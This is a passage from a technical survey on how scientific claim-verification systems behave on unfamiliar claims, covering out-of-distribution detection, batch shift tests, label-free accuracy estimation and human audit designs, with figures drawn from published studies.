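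Prompting had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, and in the strictest version they also had it list the parts first. It then rejected more of the new false claims, but also more of the true ones. When true acceptances were plotted against false ones, its results under the different prompts fell on a single curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve. A developer can choose a point on such a curve according to how much each kind of error matters, but this only changes the threshold and doesn't make the model read better. Training an open 8-billion-parameter model on claims of this kind also mostly made it reject more.

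They argue that the models have the relevant facts but cannot combine them. Adding the five basic facts to the prompt did not consistently improve the results. Adding the relationships helped somewhat, and adding the conclusions as well brought performance close to the maximum on clinical trials and tables. However, the added relationships and conclusions include the correct version of whatever GPT-5-mini had corrupted, so the model only has to notice that two statements disagree. The extra text also shows it which part of the claim to check. The experiment shows that the models can spot the error when given the correct version, but it doesn't settle whether they had been unable to combine the facts or had not tried. The weak results from listing every part first give some support to the idea that they were unable to.

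Larger models did better, but they still rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 73.4% of the new ones. The paper dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Claims newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a result published after its training data ended, so a lower score on newer claims may show how much it relied on memory. Developers record when the evidence for each claim first became public, divide the claims at the model's cutoff date, and give the verifier the evidence for both groups. They also test both groups without evidence to see whether the model can judge more of the older claims from memory.

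The relevant date is when the evidence first appeared, which can be well before the dataset was released. Ai and colleagues drew some of their biology claims from a database and treated interactions added in its 2025 release as supported. But a database can add an interaction years after researchers reported it. When given no evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on about 71% of the claims from this database that it answered, which suggests that much of the material was not new to it. A preprint, conference talk or press release can also reveal a result long before a journal publishes it.

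For three databases last updated before 2025, Ai and colleagues also removed the claims that a language model could answer correctly without searching. This reduces the benefit of memory, but the remaining claims are partly those that the model gets wrong. On the nuclear physics claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% without evidence and was right on only a third of those. That low score is partly a result of the filter, so it isn't a reliable measure of what the model knows about nuclear physics. The verdicts were also unbalanced, with 77 of the 85 remaining claims supported. Always answering "supported" would agree with the experts on 91% of them, while the best system agreed on 52%.

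In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared scores before and after each model's cutoff on a large scale, though for forecasting rather than verification. They asked models to predict 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 without showing them the published results. On multiple-choice questions about which method would succeed, GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% for advances after its August 2025 cutoff, 3.8 points lower than for earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a January 2025 cutoff, the difference was 6.3 points. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was close to chance both before its cutoff (50.3%) and after it (49.1%).

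We can learn little from these results about how a verifier uses evidence, because the models had to forecast. But the results do show that a model doesn't necessarily recall a finding published before the cutoff, or at least doesn't necessarily use it when the question is phrased as a forecast. A verifier that scores equally well on old and new claims may be reading the evidence well, or it may never have remembered the old findings. The test without evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

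New claims may also be harder, or about other subjects. A second model whose cutoff is later than both groups of claims can serve as a control. If the first model scores 85% on the older claims and 75% on the newer ones, while the second scores 88% and 84%, the newer claims seem to be about 4 points harder, and the other 6 points of the first model's drop may be due to memory. This assumes that greater difficulty would affect both models equally. An old model can also help rule out memory. RoBERTa dates from 2019, before any research on COVID-19, so a good score on HealthVer can't come from memorized findings, although it could still come from cues in the wording.

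Such a test needs more new claims than developers might expect. With 100 claims in each group and accuracy near 80%, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which falls to about 5 with 500 claims in each group.

Overturned findings make a sharper test because memory and current evidence support opposite verdicts. If doctors once recommended a treatment and a large trial later found it useless, a verifier should reject the claim that it works after reading the trial, but will accept the claim if it relies on older memories. Ai and colleagues' dataset contains such findings, including planets that astronomers announced and later ruled out, but their overall scores don't show how often a model repeated the outdated verdict. Developers could measure this by supplying the newer evidence for each overturned finding and counting how often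 the verifier still returns the old verdict. They should also include findings that newer evidence has confirmed, since a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

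## Detecting unfamiliar claims while the system runs

Most of the checks so far need labelled claims or edited evidence, so developers run them before release. Once the system is in use, claims arrive without labels, and operators can examine only the claims, the evidence and the verifier's outputs. They can look for a single unfamiliar claim, such as the first claim about ice sheets to reach a biomedical verifier, or for a change across a whole batch. If 500 ordinary claims about one vaccine arrive in a week, for example, each may resemble the source claims even though the mix of topics has changed.

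### Scoring one claim

A detector gives each claim–evidence pair a score and flags the pair if the score crosses a threshold. Three common scores predate current language models, and operators can add them to a verifier without retraining it.

Maximum softmax probability, proposed in 2016, is the verifier's confidence in its top verdict:

s(x) = max P(y | x), over the three verdicts y

A verifier that gives "supported" 0.50, NEI 0.40 and "refuted" 0.10 has a score of 0.50, the highest of the three probabilities. With three verdicts, the lowest possible score is one third. A low score suggests that a claim is unfamiliar, because scores tend to be lower for inputs unlike the model's training data.

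The other two scores use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text internally. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair's embedding e(x) lies from the average embedding μ of the training pairs with each verdict c, and takes the smallest result:

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. If the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a pair 5 units from the average scores 25 if it deviates in the first direction and 0.25 if it deviates in the second.

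Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from e(x) to the closest training embedding. It works better than distance to the average embedding when the training claims form separate clusters, because a claim halfway between two clusters can be close to the average but far from every training claim. However, one stray training claim can make an unfamiliar claim look familiar.

For all three scores, operators can set the threshold on held-out source claims, for example at the value that flags 5% of them. This fixes the false alarm rate as long as familiar claims stay the same, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar claims the detector will catch.

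### Why confidence and distance catch different shifts

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features help to predict the label. Background features, such as topic and style, do not. By Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) ∝ P(semantic features | y) × P × P(y)

Background features are equally common under every label, so their factor is the same for every verdict and cancels out. An ideal verifier would therefore stay equally confident if the claims moved from medicine to climate but agreed or disagreed with their evidence as plainly as before. Its confidence should change when the meaning changes, as with a recommendation ("everyone should take drug A") that fits none of the three verdicts. A measure of how unusual the whole text is responds to both kinds of change, but it may miss a new meaning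 among many familiar background features.

To test this, Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here GPT-2). Like embedding distance, perplexity measures unfamiliarity without using the label. They report AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that a random unfamiliar text is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table shows six of their 14 pairs of datasets.

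| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | no correct label exists |
| DBPedia, four categories | DBPedia, other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | no correct label exists |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Inference, other genres (MNLI) | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
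| Inference (SNLI) | Inference, other domain (RTE) | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| Inference (RTE) | Inference (SNLI) | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |

Topic is semantic in the first row because the classifier had to name it, but it would be background for a claim verifier. The natural language inference datasets are closest to claim verification.

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. But the last column suggests that confidence is more useful than its AUROC implies. Perplexity separated Yelp and MNLI from their familiar texts almost equally well, though accuracy held on one and fell by 12 points on the other. Confidence had an AUROC above 75 on only five of the 12 background shifts, and these were the same five where accuracy fell by more than 6 points. Confidence was therefore a fairly good sign of a drop in accuracy, even though it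 was a poor sign of unfamiliar text, which is why some methods use it to estimate accuracy.

Confidence is much less useful when a verifier relies on a shortcut. If it has learned that "not" means refuted, it will assign high confidence to its verdict on any claim containing "not". Arora and colleagues found that confidence and perplexity both generally failed on datasets built to expose such cues. Perplexity had a further weakness because repeated phrases make a text easier to predict, so it looks familiar.

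Embedding distance can also fail to detect a new topic, depending on where the embeddings come from. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7, barely above chance, because the classifier could sort its training images without the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger image models, keeping only the most useful dimensions of the embeddings raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those dimensions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the dimensions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

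Something similar could happen with a verifier trained only to separate three verdicts, whose final embeddings may keep little information about a claim's field. Embeddings from a general-purpose text model are probably better for detecting a new topic, although they may respond to many differences that don't affect the verdict. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods can't be fixed to detect inputs from a different distribution, even with larger models or hybrid scores. Their objection is fair when the scores are used to test where a claim came from. An operator who mainly wants to find wrong verdicts can still use the scores if they identify errors better than random sampling would.

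### The Similarity-Distance-Magnitude estimator

Some newer methods combine the signals. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, replaces the softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores z into probabilities, with:

P(verdict i) = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d × z_c)

The similarity q is the number of consecutive training examples, starting from the nearest, that the model classified correctly and with the same label it predicts for the new input. The distance term d runs from 0 to 1 and compares the new input's distance to its nearest training example with the same distance for held-out calibration examples. It is 0 when the new input is further from the training data than every calibration example. The magnitude z is the model's ordinary raw score.

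Suppose a model gives "true" a raw score of 2 and "false" a raw score of 0. The ordinary softmax gives "true" a probability of 88%, wherever the statement lies. The new formula gives 99.6% with twenty matching neighbours and d = 0.9, but 61% with one matching neighbour and d = 0.2. When d = 0, it gives 50%, however large the raw scores are.

The full estimator then determines whether to return a prediction. It compares each output with those of the calibration examples and lowers it by a margin of √(ln 40 / 2n), where n is the number of comparable examples. The margin is 0.14 with 100 comparable examples and 0.04 with 1,000. Next, the estimator searches for a cutoff on a rescaled version of q. Above this cutoff, at least 95% of the calibration examples of each label must receive a probability of 0.95 or more for that label. Finally, it repeats the training ten times on different random splits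 and raises the cutoff according to how much the cutoff varied between them. On the fact-checking data described below, the final cutoff requires at least ten matching neighbours in a row. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) presents a simpler version, which keeps the formula and sets thresholds on the neighbour count and the probability. If no thresholds meet the target on the calibration data, the search fails, which is a sign to the developers that the model is too weak or that there is too little data.

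Schmaltz tested the full estimator on short factual statements that a model had to judge true or false. The 6,000 training and calibration statements came from templates and a knowledge base. A language model wrote each of the 245 test statements as a continuation of a true statement, and people labelled the results. The test statements look much like the training statements, but a model without a rejection rule got only 62.9% of them right.

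| Rule for answering | Share of statements answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, ordinary softmax | 100% | 62.9% |
| Answer everything, new formula | 100% | 64.1% |
| Softmax confidence of at least 0.95 | 40% | 82.8% |
| The same, after recalibration on the source | 37% | 87.9% |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude estimator | 13% | 100% |

The new formula hardly improves the model's judgements. The gain comes from leaving most statements unclassified, and the estimator classified only about 32. With no errors in 32, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%, so the result doesn't establish the target accuracy of 95%. All 32 were true statements that the model classified as true, so the estimator didn't help identify false ones. The rules also classify very different shares of the statements, and a fairer comparison would raise the softmax threshold until that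 rule also classified 13%.

A larger test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions shows the advantage over a fixed threshold more clearly. Schmaltz had access only to the model's text and token probabilities, and reduced each answer to seven numbers. A threshold of 0.95 on the answer's probability gave 92.1% accuracy on the familiar questions and 87.0% on a harder set. The estimator's accuracy was 95.7% on the familiar questions and 95.8% on the harder ones, while the share it answered fell from 38% to 22%. When the questions change, a detector should stay accurate by answering fewer of them, as this one did. An operator could build one in the same way for a verifier behind a commercial interface.

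But it needed 102,000 labelled questions for training and calibration, far more than SciFact contains. The fact-checking experiment also gave the models no evidence to read, so it tested their recall more than their reading. Schmaltz works at Reexpress AI, whose models several of the experiments use, so independent tests on scientific claims would be more convincing. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the older detectors directly to language models, adapting them to flag false statements in reasoning tasks. This method needs no further training and only one sampled answer.

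### Testing a batch

A batch test checks whether two sets of claims could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The reference set should consist of held-out source claims, because a verifier usually assigns higher confidence to claims it was trained on, and that difference alone could trigger a false alarm.

One method is to train a classifier to tell old claims from new ones. With 1,000 of each, the operator trains it on 500 old and 500 new claims and tests it on the other 1,000. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time, and an accuracy of 54% would be significant at the usual 5% level. Reading the claims that it most confidently calls new often shows what has changed. The change may be trivial, such as a new year in the dates.

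Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two embeddings a similarity near 1 if they are close and near 0 if they are far apart:

MMD² = average similarity among old claims + average similarity among new claims − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If the average similarity between old and new falls to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.6, the result is 0.2. To judge whether this could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

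A third approach uses only the verifier's outputs. A chi-squared test compares how often each verdict occurs in the source and new claims. If 1,000 source claims gave 400 supported, 200 refuted and 400 NEI, and 1,000 new ones give 460, 190 and 350, the statistic is 7.8, above the 5% critical value of 6.0. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the verifier's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. For each verdict, it finds the largest gap between the source and new cumulative distributions of that verdict's probability. Because there are three verdicts, each test needs a stricter significance level of 0.05/3.

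In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two sets of small images, which they altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected, by number of new images.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
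| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier for old against new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD, with the best representation tested | 43% | 61% | not run |

Testing the probabilities worked best overall, and it takes almost no extra work if the pipeline already stores them. All of these results come from images, so the ranking may differ for claims. Even this method had trouble with shifts that affected only part of the batch. When 10% of the images had changed, it detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. When every image had changed, the figures were 64% and 84%. It also had trouble detecting the removal of some images of one class, which resembles a fall in the share of one verdict. It detected that shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

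Lipton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to test the outputs. They prove that under label shift, the shares of predicted labels change if and only if the shares of true labels do. The proof requires an invertible confusion matrix, which means the verifier's pattern of answers for one true verdict must not be a mixture of its patterns for the others. A verifier that treats NEI claims exactly like supported ones fails this condition, and its shares of predicted labels would not change if NEI claims replaced supported ones.

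When label shift does not hold, a rise in wrongly accepted claims can hide a fall in correctly accepted ones. The verifier from earlier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 450 + 50 = 500. If only 400 are true and the false claims come from a harder field, where it accepts 23.3% of them, it accepts 360 + 140 = 500 again. A chart of its verdicts would show no change, even though the share of accepted claims that are true has fallen from 90% to 72%.

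Batch tests can also be too sensitive. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes with training and test sets that researchers generally treat as equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly statistically significant difference between them, largely because of sixes in the training set that lean slightly to the right. They judged the difference harmless. With enough claims, nearly any difference becomes significant, so the size of the change deserves more attention than the p-value.

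Repeated testing adds false alarms. Four tests a week at the 5% level would produce about ten a year even if nothing changed. The tests also assume that claims arrive independently, which is false when a rumour brings in fifty near-copies of one claim.

### What to monitor

Since different changes leave traces in different places, an operator should keep records from every stage of the pipeline.

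| Record | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | A new field, kind of author or level of detail | New evidence for the same claims |
| Retrieved evidence | A new collection, or whole abstracts in place of single statements | A new labelling rule |
| Retrieval scores | A collection with little on the new subject | Related evidence that does not settle the claim |
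| Verdict shares and probabilities | A new mix of true and false claims, or new errors | Changes that cancel out |

SciFact-Open shows why monitoring claims alone is not enough. Only the collection of abstracts grew, so a monitor on claim text would have detected no change. Tracking how many abstracts a system labels as supporting or refuting each claim would have been more informative. For VerT5erini, the published precision and recall imply a rise from about 0.9 such abstracts per claim to 4.4. Any operator would notice that rise, so output monitoring would have caught the increase in false evidence. For MultiVerS, they imply a rise only from about 0.7 to 0.9, although its recall fell sharply, so output monitoring might easily have overlooked the missing evidence.

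Retrieval scores can reveal claims that the collection doesn't cover. For systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024) compares a new query's relevance to the collection with that of queries the collection is known to cover, and flags the query if its relevance is unusually low. For a batch of new queries, it uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the batch with the covered queries. An operator without a set of covered queries can generate synthetic ones from the collection, but the limit on false alarms is then no longer guaranteed, because real users may phrase things differently.

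### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 190 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are right. This percentage is low because so few of the claims are unfamiliar. If half of them were, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 500 false ones, and 90% would be right.

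| False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar claims in 10,000 | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 1,170 | 16% |
| 1% | 200 | 288 | 66% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5,250 | 90% |

The detector in this example is very good. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar claims both follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is about 98, close to the best that perplexity achieved in the tests by Arora and colleagues. Confidence reached an AUROC of 75.6 on the move from SNLI to MNLI. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag about 75% of familiar claims to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, raising about 7,500 alarms to find the same 190 claims.

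The verifier may still be right about a claim that the detector correctly flags as unfamiliar. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 30% of unfamiliar claims and 10% of familiar ones, and that the false alarms fall on familiar claims at random. Only 60 of its 1,040 errors are on unfamiliar claims. The 1,170 flagged claims include 57 of those 60 errors and 98 errors on familiar claims, for a total of 155. A reviewer who reads every flagged claim finds an error in 13% of them, hardly more than the 10.4% in a random sample, and the other 885 errors are never reviewed. When unfamiliar claims are rare, a detector is better at revealing a new use of the system than at reducing its errors.

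### When unfamiliarity and error come apart

An unfamiliar claim can be easy to judge. A biomedical verifier may never have seen a claim about glaciers, but it will probably return the right verdict on "the glacier lost mass between 2000 and 2020" if the abstract reports the same loss over the same years. Similarly, the film-review classifier's accuracy rose slightly on Yelp reviews, even though perplexity identified them as new almost perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues' tests correctly detected that new photographs of objects were taken from different angles, but the classifier was no less accurate on them.

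The reverse happens when the labelling rule changes. Suppose a service tuned on HealthVer, which accepts support for part of a claim, gets a new client who requires evidence for every part. When a passage supports only part of a claim, the verifier still confidently returns "supported", but the correct verdict is now NEI. If 8% of claims are of this kind and the verifier judged them correctly under the old rule, its accuracy immediately falls from 90% to 82%.

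If the rule for assigning verdicts changes but the distribution of claims and evidence does not, no test on unlabelled inputs can detect the change. Embeddings, distances, retrieval scores and verdict probabilities are all computed from the claim and its evidence, so their distributions stay the same too. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however many claims it examines and however good its model is. Lipton and colleagues point out more generally that detecting and correcting a shift without target labels is impossible unless one assumes something about how inputs and labels can change together.

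Outdated evidence is also hard to detect. If a large trial overturns the evidence for a treatment but nobody adds the trial to the collection, the retriever keeps returning the old abstracts, the verifier keeps accepting the old claim, and none of the scores change.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that look most characteristic of the new batch and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their image tests, this needed far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, and it identified which shifts were harmful. It would not help with the new client's rule, because the affected claims look no more characteristic of the new batch than the others do. To find them, the operator needs to know that the rule has changed, or to have people label a random sample of claims under the current rule.

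## Estimating accuracy on new claims with few or no labels

A shift test can detect that the claims have changed, but it can't measure how many verdicts are now wrong. Some methods estimate this from the verifier's outputs alone. They cost almost nothing, but they rely on assumptions about the shift that are hard to check. The alternative is to pay people to label some of the new claims, and a useful estimate takes fewer labels than one might expect.

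### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which predicts accuracy by counting low-confidence verdicts. An operator with 1,000 labelled source claims, kept out of training, would use it as follows:

1. Run the verifier on the source claims and record its confidence in each verdict. Suppose that 120 verdicts (12%) are wrong.
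2. Choose the confidence cut-off below which 120 of the source claims fall.
3. Run the verifier on the unlabelled target claims and count the share below the same cut-off. If it is 30%, the predicted accuracy is 70%.

The verdicts below the cut-off are not all wrong, and those above it are not all right. The method needs these two exceptions to cancel out:

predicted accuracy − true accuracy = share of claims wrong and above the cut-off − share right and below it

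The choice of cut-off makes this difference zero on the source claims, but it may not stay zero on the target claims. Suppose 20% of all target claims are wrong and below the cut-off, and 10% are right and below it. The predicted accuracy is then 70%, which is correct if another 10% are wrong but above the cut-off. If 25% are wrong but above it, the true accuracy is only 55%.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on images, where it usually beat older methods such as averaging the model's confidence. On two language tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for product reviews and 7.1 points for toxic comments. It did worse on four datasets where familiar categories contained new kinds of objects, with average errors of about 7 to 18 points. Of the shifts tested, this is probably the closest match to claims from a new field.

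They also tested ATC on an artificial problem in which a classifier relies partly on a shortcut. ATC's estimates stayed accurate as the shortcut became less reliable, because the shortcut then conflicted more often with the real evidence, which lowered the classifier's confidence. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the real evidence also becomes weaker, because the classifier then follows the shortcut confidently even when it is wrong. A verifier that has learned that "not" means refuted could fail this way on claims with subtle evidence.

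Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true source claims and 25% of false ones. Half of the source claims are true, so it accepts 60% of them, but it accepts only 32% of the target claims. If only the share of true claims has changed (label shift), a tenth of the target claims are true and the verifier's accuracy is 77%. If instead the subject mix has changed, and the verifier's acceptances and rejections are each as likely to be correct as before, the same unlabelled verdicts imply an accuracy of 89%.

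### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement between models instead of confidence. They took many neural networks trained for the same task and measured how often each pair gave the same answer on source data and on target data. On many datasets, the pairs fell close to a straight line when plotted, and the models' accuracies fell close to almost the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no target labels, and use it to predict accuracy:

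Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope a and intercept b come from the line for agreement. If a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a verifier that is 88% accurate on the source should be about 74% accurate on the target.

Unlike ATC, this method has a partial check, since pairs that don't fall close to a line give the operator a reason to distrust the estimate. The average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight image shifts where the pairs did fall close to a line, and about 5 points on two where they didn't. Copies saved during a single training run also gave good estimates, so the operator doesn't need to train dozens of verifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in language models fine-tuned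 to answer questions.

The check doesn't catch an error that all the models share. If verifiers tuned on HealthVer all accept partly supported claims that a new client wants labelled NEI, they agree as often as before, so neither the line nor ATC shows any loss of accuracy. Agreement is also less informative when there are only three possible verdicts, because two verifiers that are both wrong would agree half the time even if they chose between the two wrong verdicts at random.

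Language models share errors much more often than they would by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so adding a stronger model as a second checker may help less than an operator expects.

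### Tests on current language models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested ATC on nine open language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They set the cut-off on one to four of ten maths and science benchmarks and predicted accuracy on the rest. They tried 17 measures of the model's uncertainty about each token it wrote as the confidence score. The typical error in predicted accuracy ranged from 8 points with the best measure to 20 with the worst.

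They also trained small classifiers to predict whether each answer was right, then averaged the predictions to estimate accuracy. With labels from only one benchmark, the typical error was between 20 and 27 points, depending on the language model. With labels from four, it fell to between 6 and 16. The classifiers did best when the labelled questions were neither mostly easy nor mostly hard. An operator who sets a cut-off on SciFact alone may therefore get a poor estimate, and should probably add claims of varied difficulty from other datasets.

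A prompted verifier may not provide a useful confidence score. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge 500 SciFact claims and return its verdicts in a structured format. The probability of the answer token was above 0.999 for 99.4% of the claims, and it barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones (an AUROC of 51). A cut-off on such a score would depend on tiny differences that carry almost no information. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, including Anthropic, which didn't provide them for any Claude model as of March 2026.

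Qi and colleagues instead scored the model's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its steps agreed with its final verdict. This raised the AUROC on SciFact to 91. However, they fitted the score on labelled SciFact claims and did not test whether a score fitted on other data would work on SciFact. A score fitted on their company's job-related data was close to chance on news summaries, with an AUROC of 52. The steps can also agree with a wrong verdict. In 59% of the model's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

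These experiments tested whether a score can pick out individual errors, not whether it can predict accuracy on a new set of claims. No published test of label-free accuracy estimation appears to use scientific claims, so an operator has no good reason to assume that the errors above apply to a scientific verifier.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, people label a random sample of the new claims, and the operator counts how many of the verifier's verdicts match. With accuracy a and n labels, the 95% margin of error is:

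margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of about 8 points either way, and 400 give about 4. The formula for this margin fails when the sample contains few or no errors. If all 100 verdicts are right, it gives a margin of zero, but the true error rate could still be about 3%.

Even a tiny audit compares well with the label-free estimates. If a system is 80% accurate, an estimate from an audit of 16 claims would be off by 8 percentage points on average, about the same error as ATC in its better tests on language models. The audit also works under any kind of shift if the sample is random and the labels are right.

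Audits are much less precise for rare verdicts. If 7.5% of claims are refuted, an audit of 400 labeled claims will include about 30 refuted ones. If the verifier's recall on those is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 30), or about 18 percentage points, so the operator can't tell whether the verifier catches a third of refuted claims or two-thirds.

The operator should also sample claims rather than claim–abstract pairs, because a verifier that misinterprets a claim will often mislabel several of the abstracts paired with it. Suppose an audit covers 400 pairs, four from each of 100 claims, and errors on the same claim have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the accuracy estimate is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent pairs, so the 400 labels give only as much precision as 160 independent ones. Near-copies of one claim cause the same problem.

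### Stratified audits

A stratified audit divides the claims into groups before anyone labels them, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the size of its group. This lets the operator label more claims in the groups where labels are most informative. The groups can be based on anything known about a claim, such as its topic or the verifier's verdict or scores.

Suppose 750 of 10,000 claims should be refuted and the verifier catches half of them. The operator could divide 400 labels like this:

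| Group | Claims | Of which should be refuted | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is "refuted" | 500 | 375 | 60 |
| Another verdict, but some sign of refutation in the scores | 1,500 | 300 | 150 |
| All other claims | 8,000 | 75 | 190 |

The margin of error on recall falls from about 18 points to about 10. A random audit would need nearly 1,200 labels to do as well. The gain depends on the verifier's scores placing most of the claims it missed in the middle group. Labelling more of the "refuted" verdicts would help very little, since the missed claims are not among them.

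The last group still needs a fair number of labels because its sample will contain only about two claims that should be refuted, each representing 42 claims in the full set. If the sample contains none, recall will appear to be 56% instead of 50%. If the verifier is confidently wrong more often than the operator assumed, those errors will also be in this group.

If an audit oversamples flagged claims, the results need to be weighted by each group's share of all claims. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and the verifier is right on 60% of the flagged claims and 90% of the rest. With 200 labels from each group, the raw accuracy in the audit is 75%, but the correct estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%.

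### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many cheap model judgements. Here a second model, the judge, says whether it thinks each of the verifier's verdicts is right. The judge may be biased, so the operator uses the human labels to correct it. Applied to accuracy, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to:

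estimate = accuracy on labelled claims + λ × (judge's approval rate on unlabelled claims − its approval rate on labelled claims)

Suppose people find that 80% of the verdicts on 400 labelled claims are right. The judge approves 87% of the same verdicts and 88% of those on 10,000 unlabelled claims. With λ = 1, the estimate is 80 + (88 − 87) = 81%. The judge approves too many verdicts, but this raises both approval rates and cancels out in the subtraction. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the judge is badly biased. With a well-chosen λ, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

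Using the judge often reduces the number of labels needed only modestly. With many unlabelled claims and the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the human labels. Suppose the judge in the example approves 95% of right verdicts and 55% of wrong ones. It then matches the human labels on 85% of the claims, but ρ is only 0.48. The margin falls from 3.9 points to 3.5, the same as adding about 120 labels to the original 400. Halving the number of labels needed would take a correlation of about 0.71.

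For comparison, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the model was right 68% of the time. If the two choices are about equally common, that would save only about 13% of the labels. A judge that shares the verifier's errors also helps little, because it approves wrong verdicts along with right ones. Here, though, shared errors only reduce the saving. In an estimate based on agreement alone, they make the verifier look more accurate than it is.

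The labelled claims must be a random sample of the new claims, since labels from the source dataset can give the wrong correction. Suppose the judge's approval rates stay at 95% for right verdicts and 55% for wrong ones, but the verifier's accuracy falls to 60% on new claims. The judge then approves 79% of its verdicts. The old labels suggest subtracting 7 points, which gives 72%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that most existing estimators are biased in this situation and recommends one that uses the two approval rates separately:

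accuracy = (79 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 60%

This gives the right answer here, but it would fail if the judge also became worse at spotting errors in the new field, which only new labels can show.

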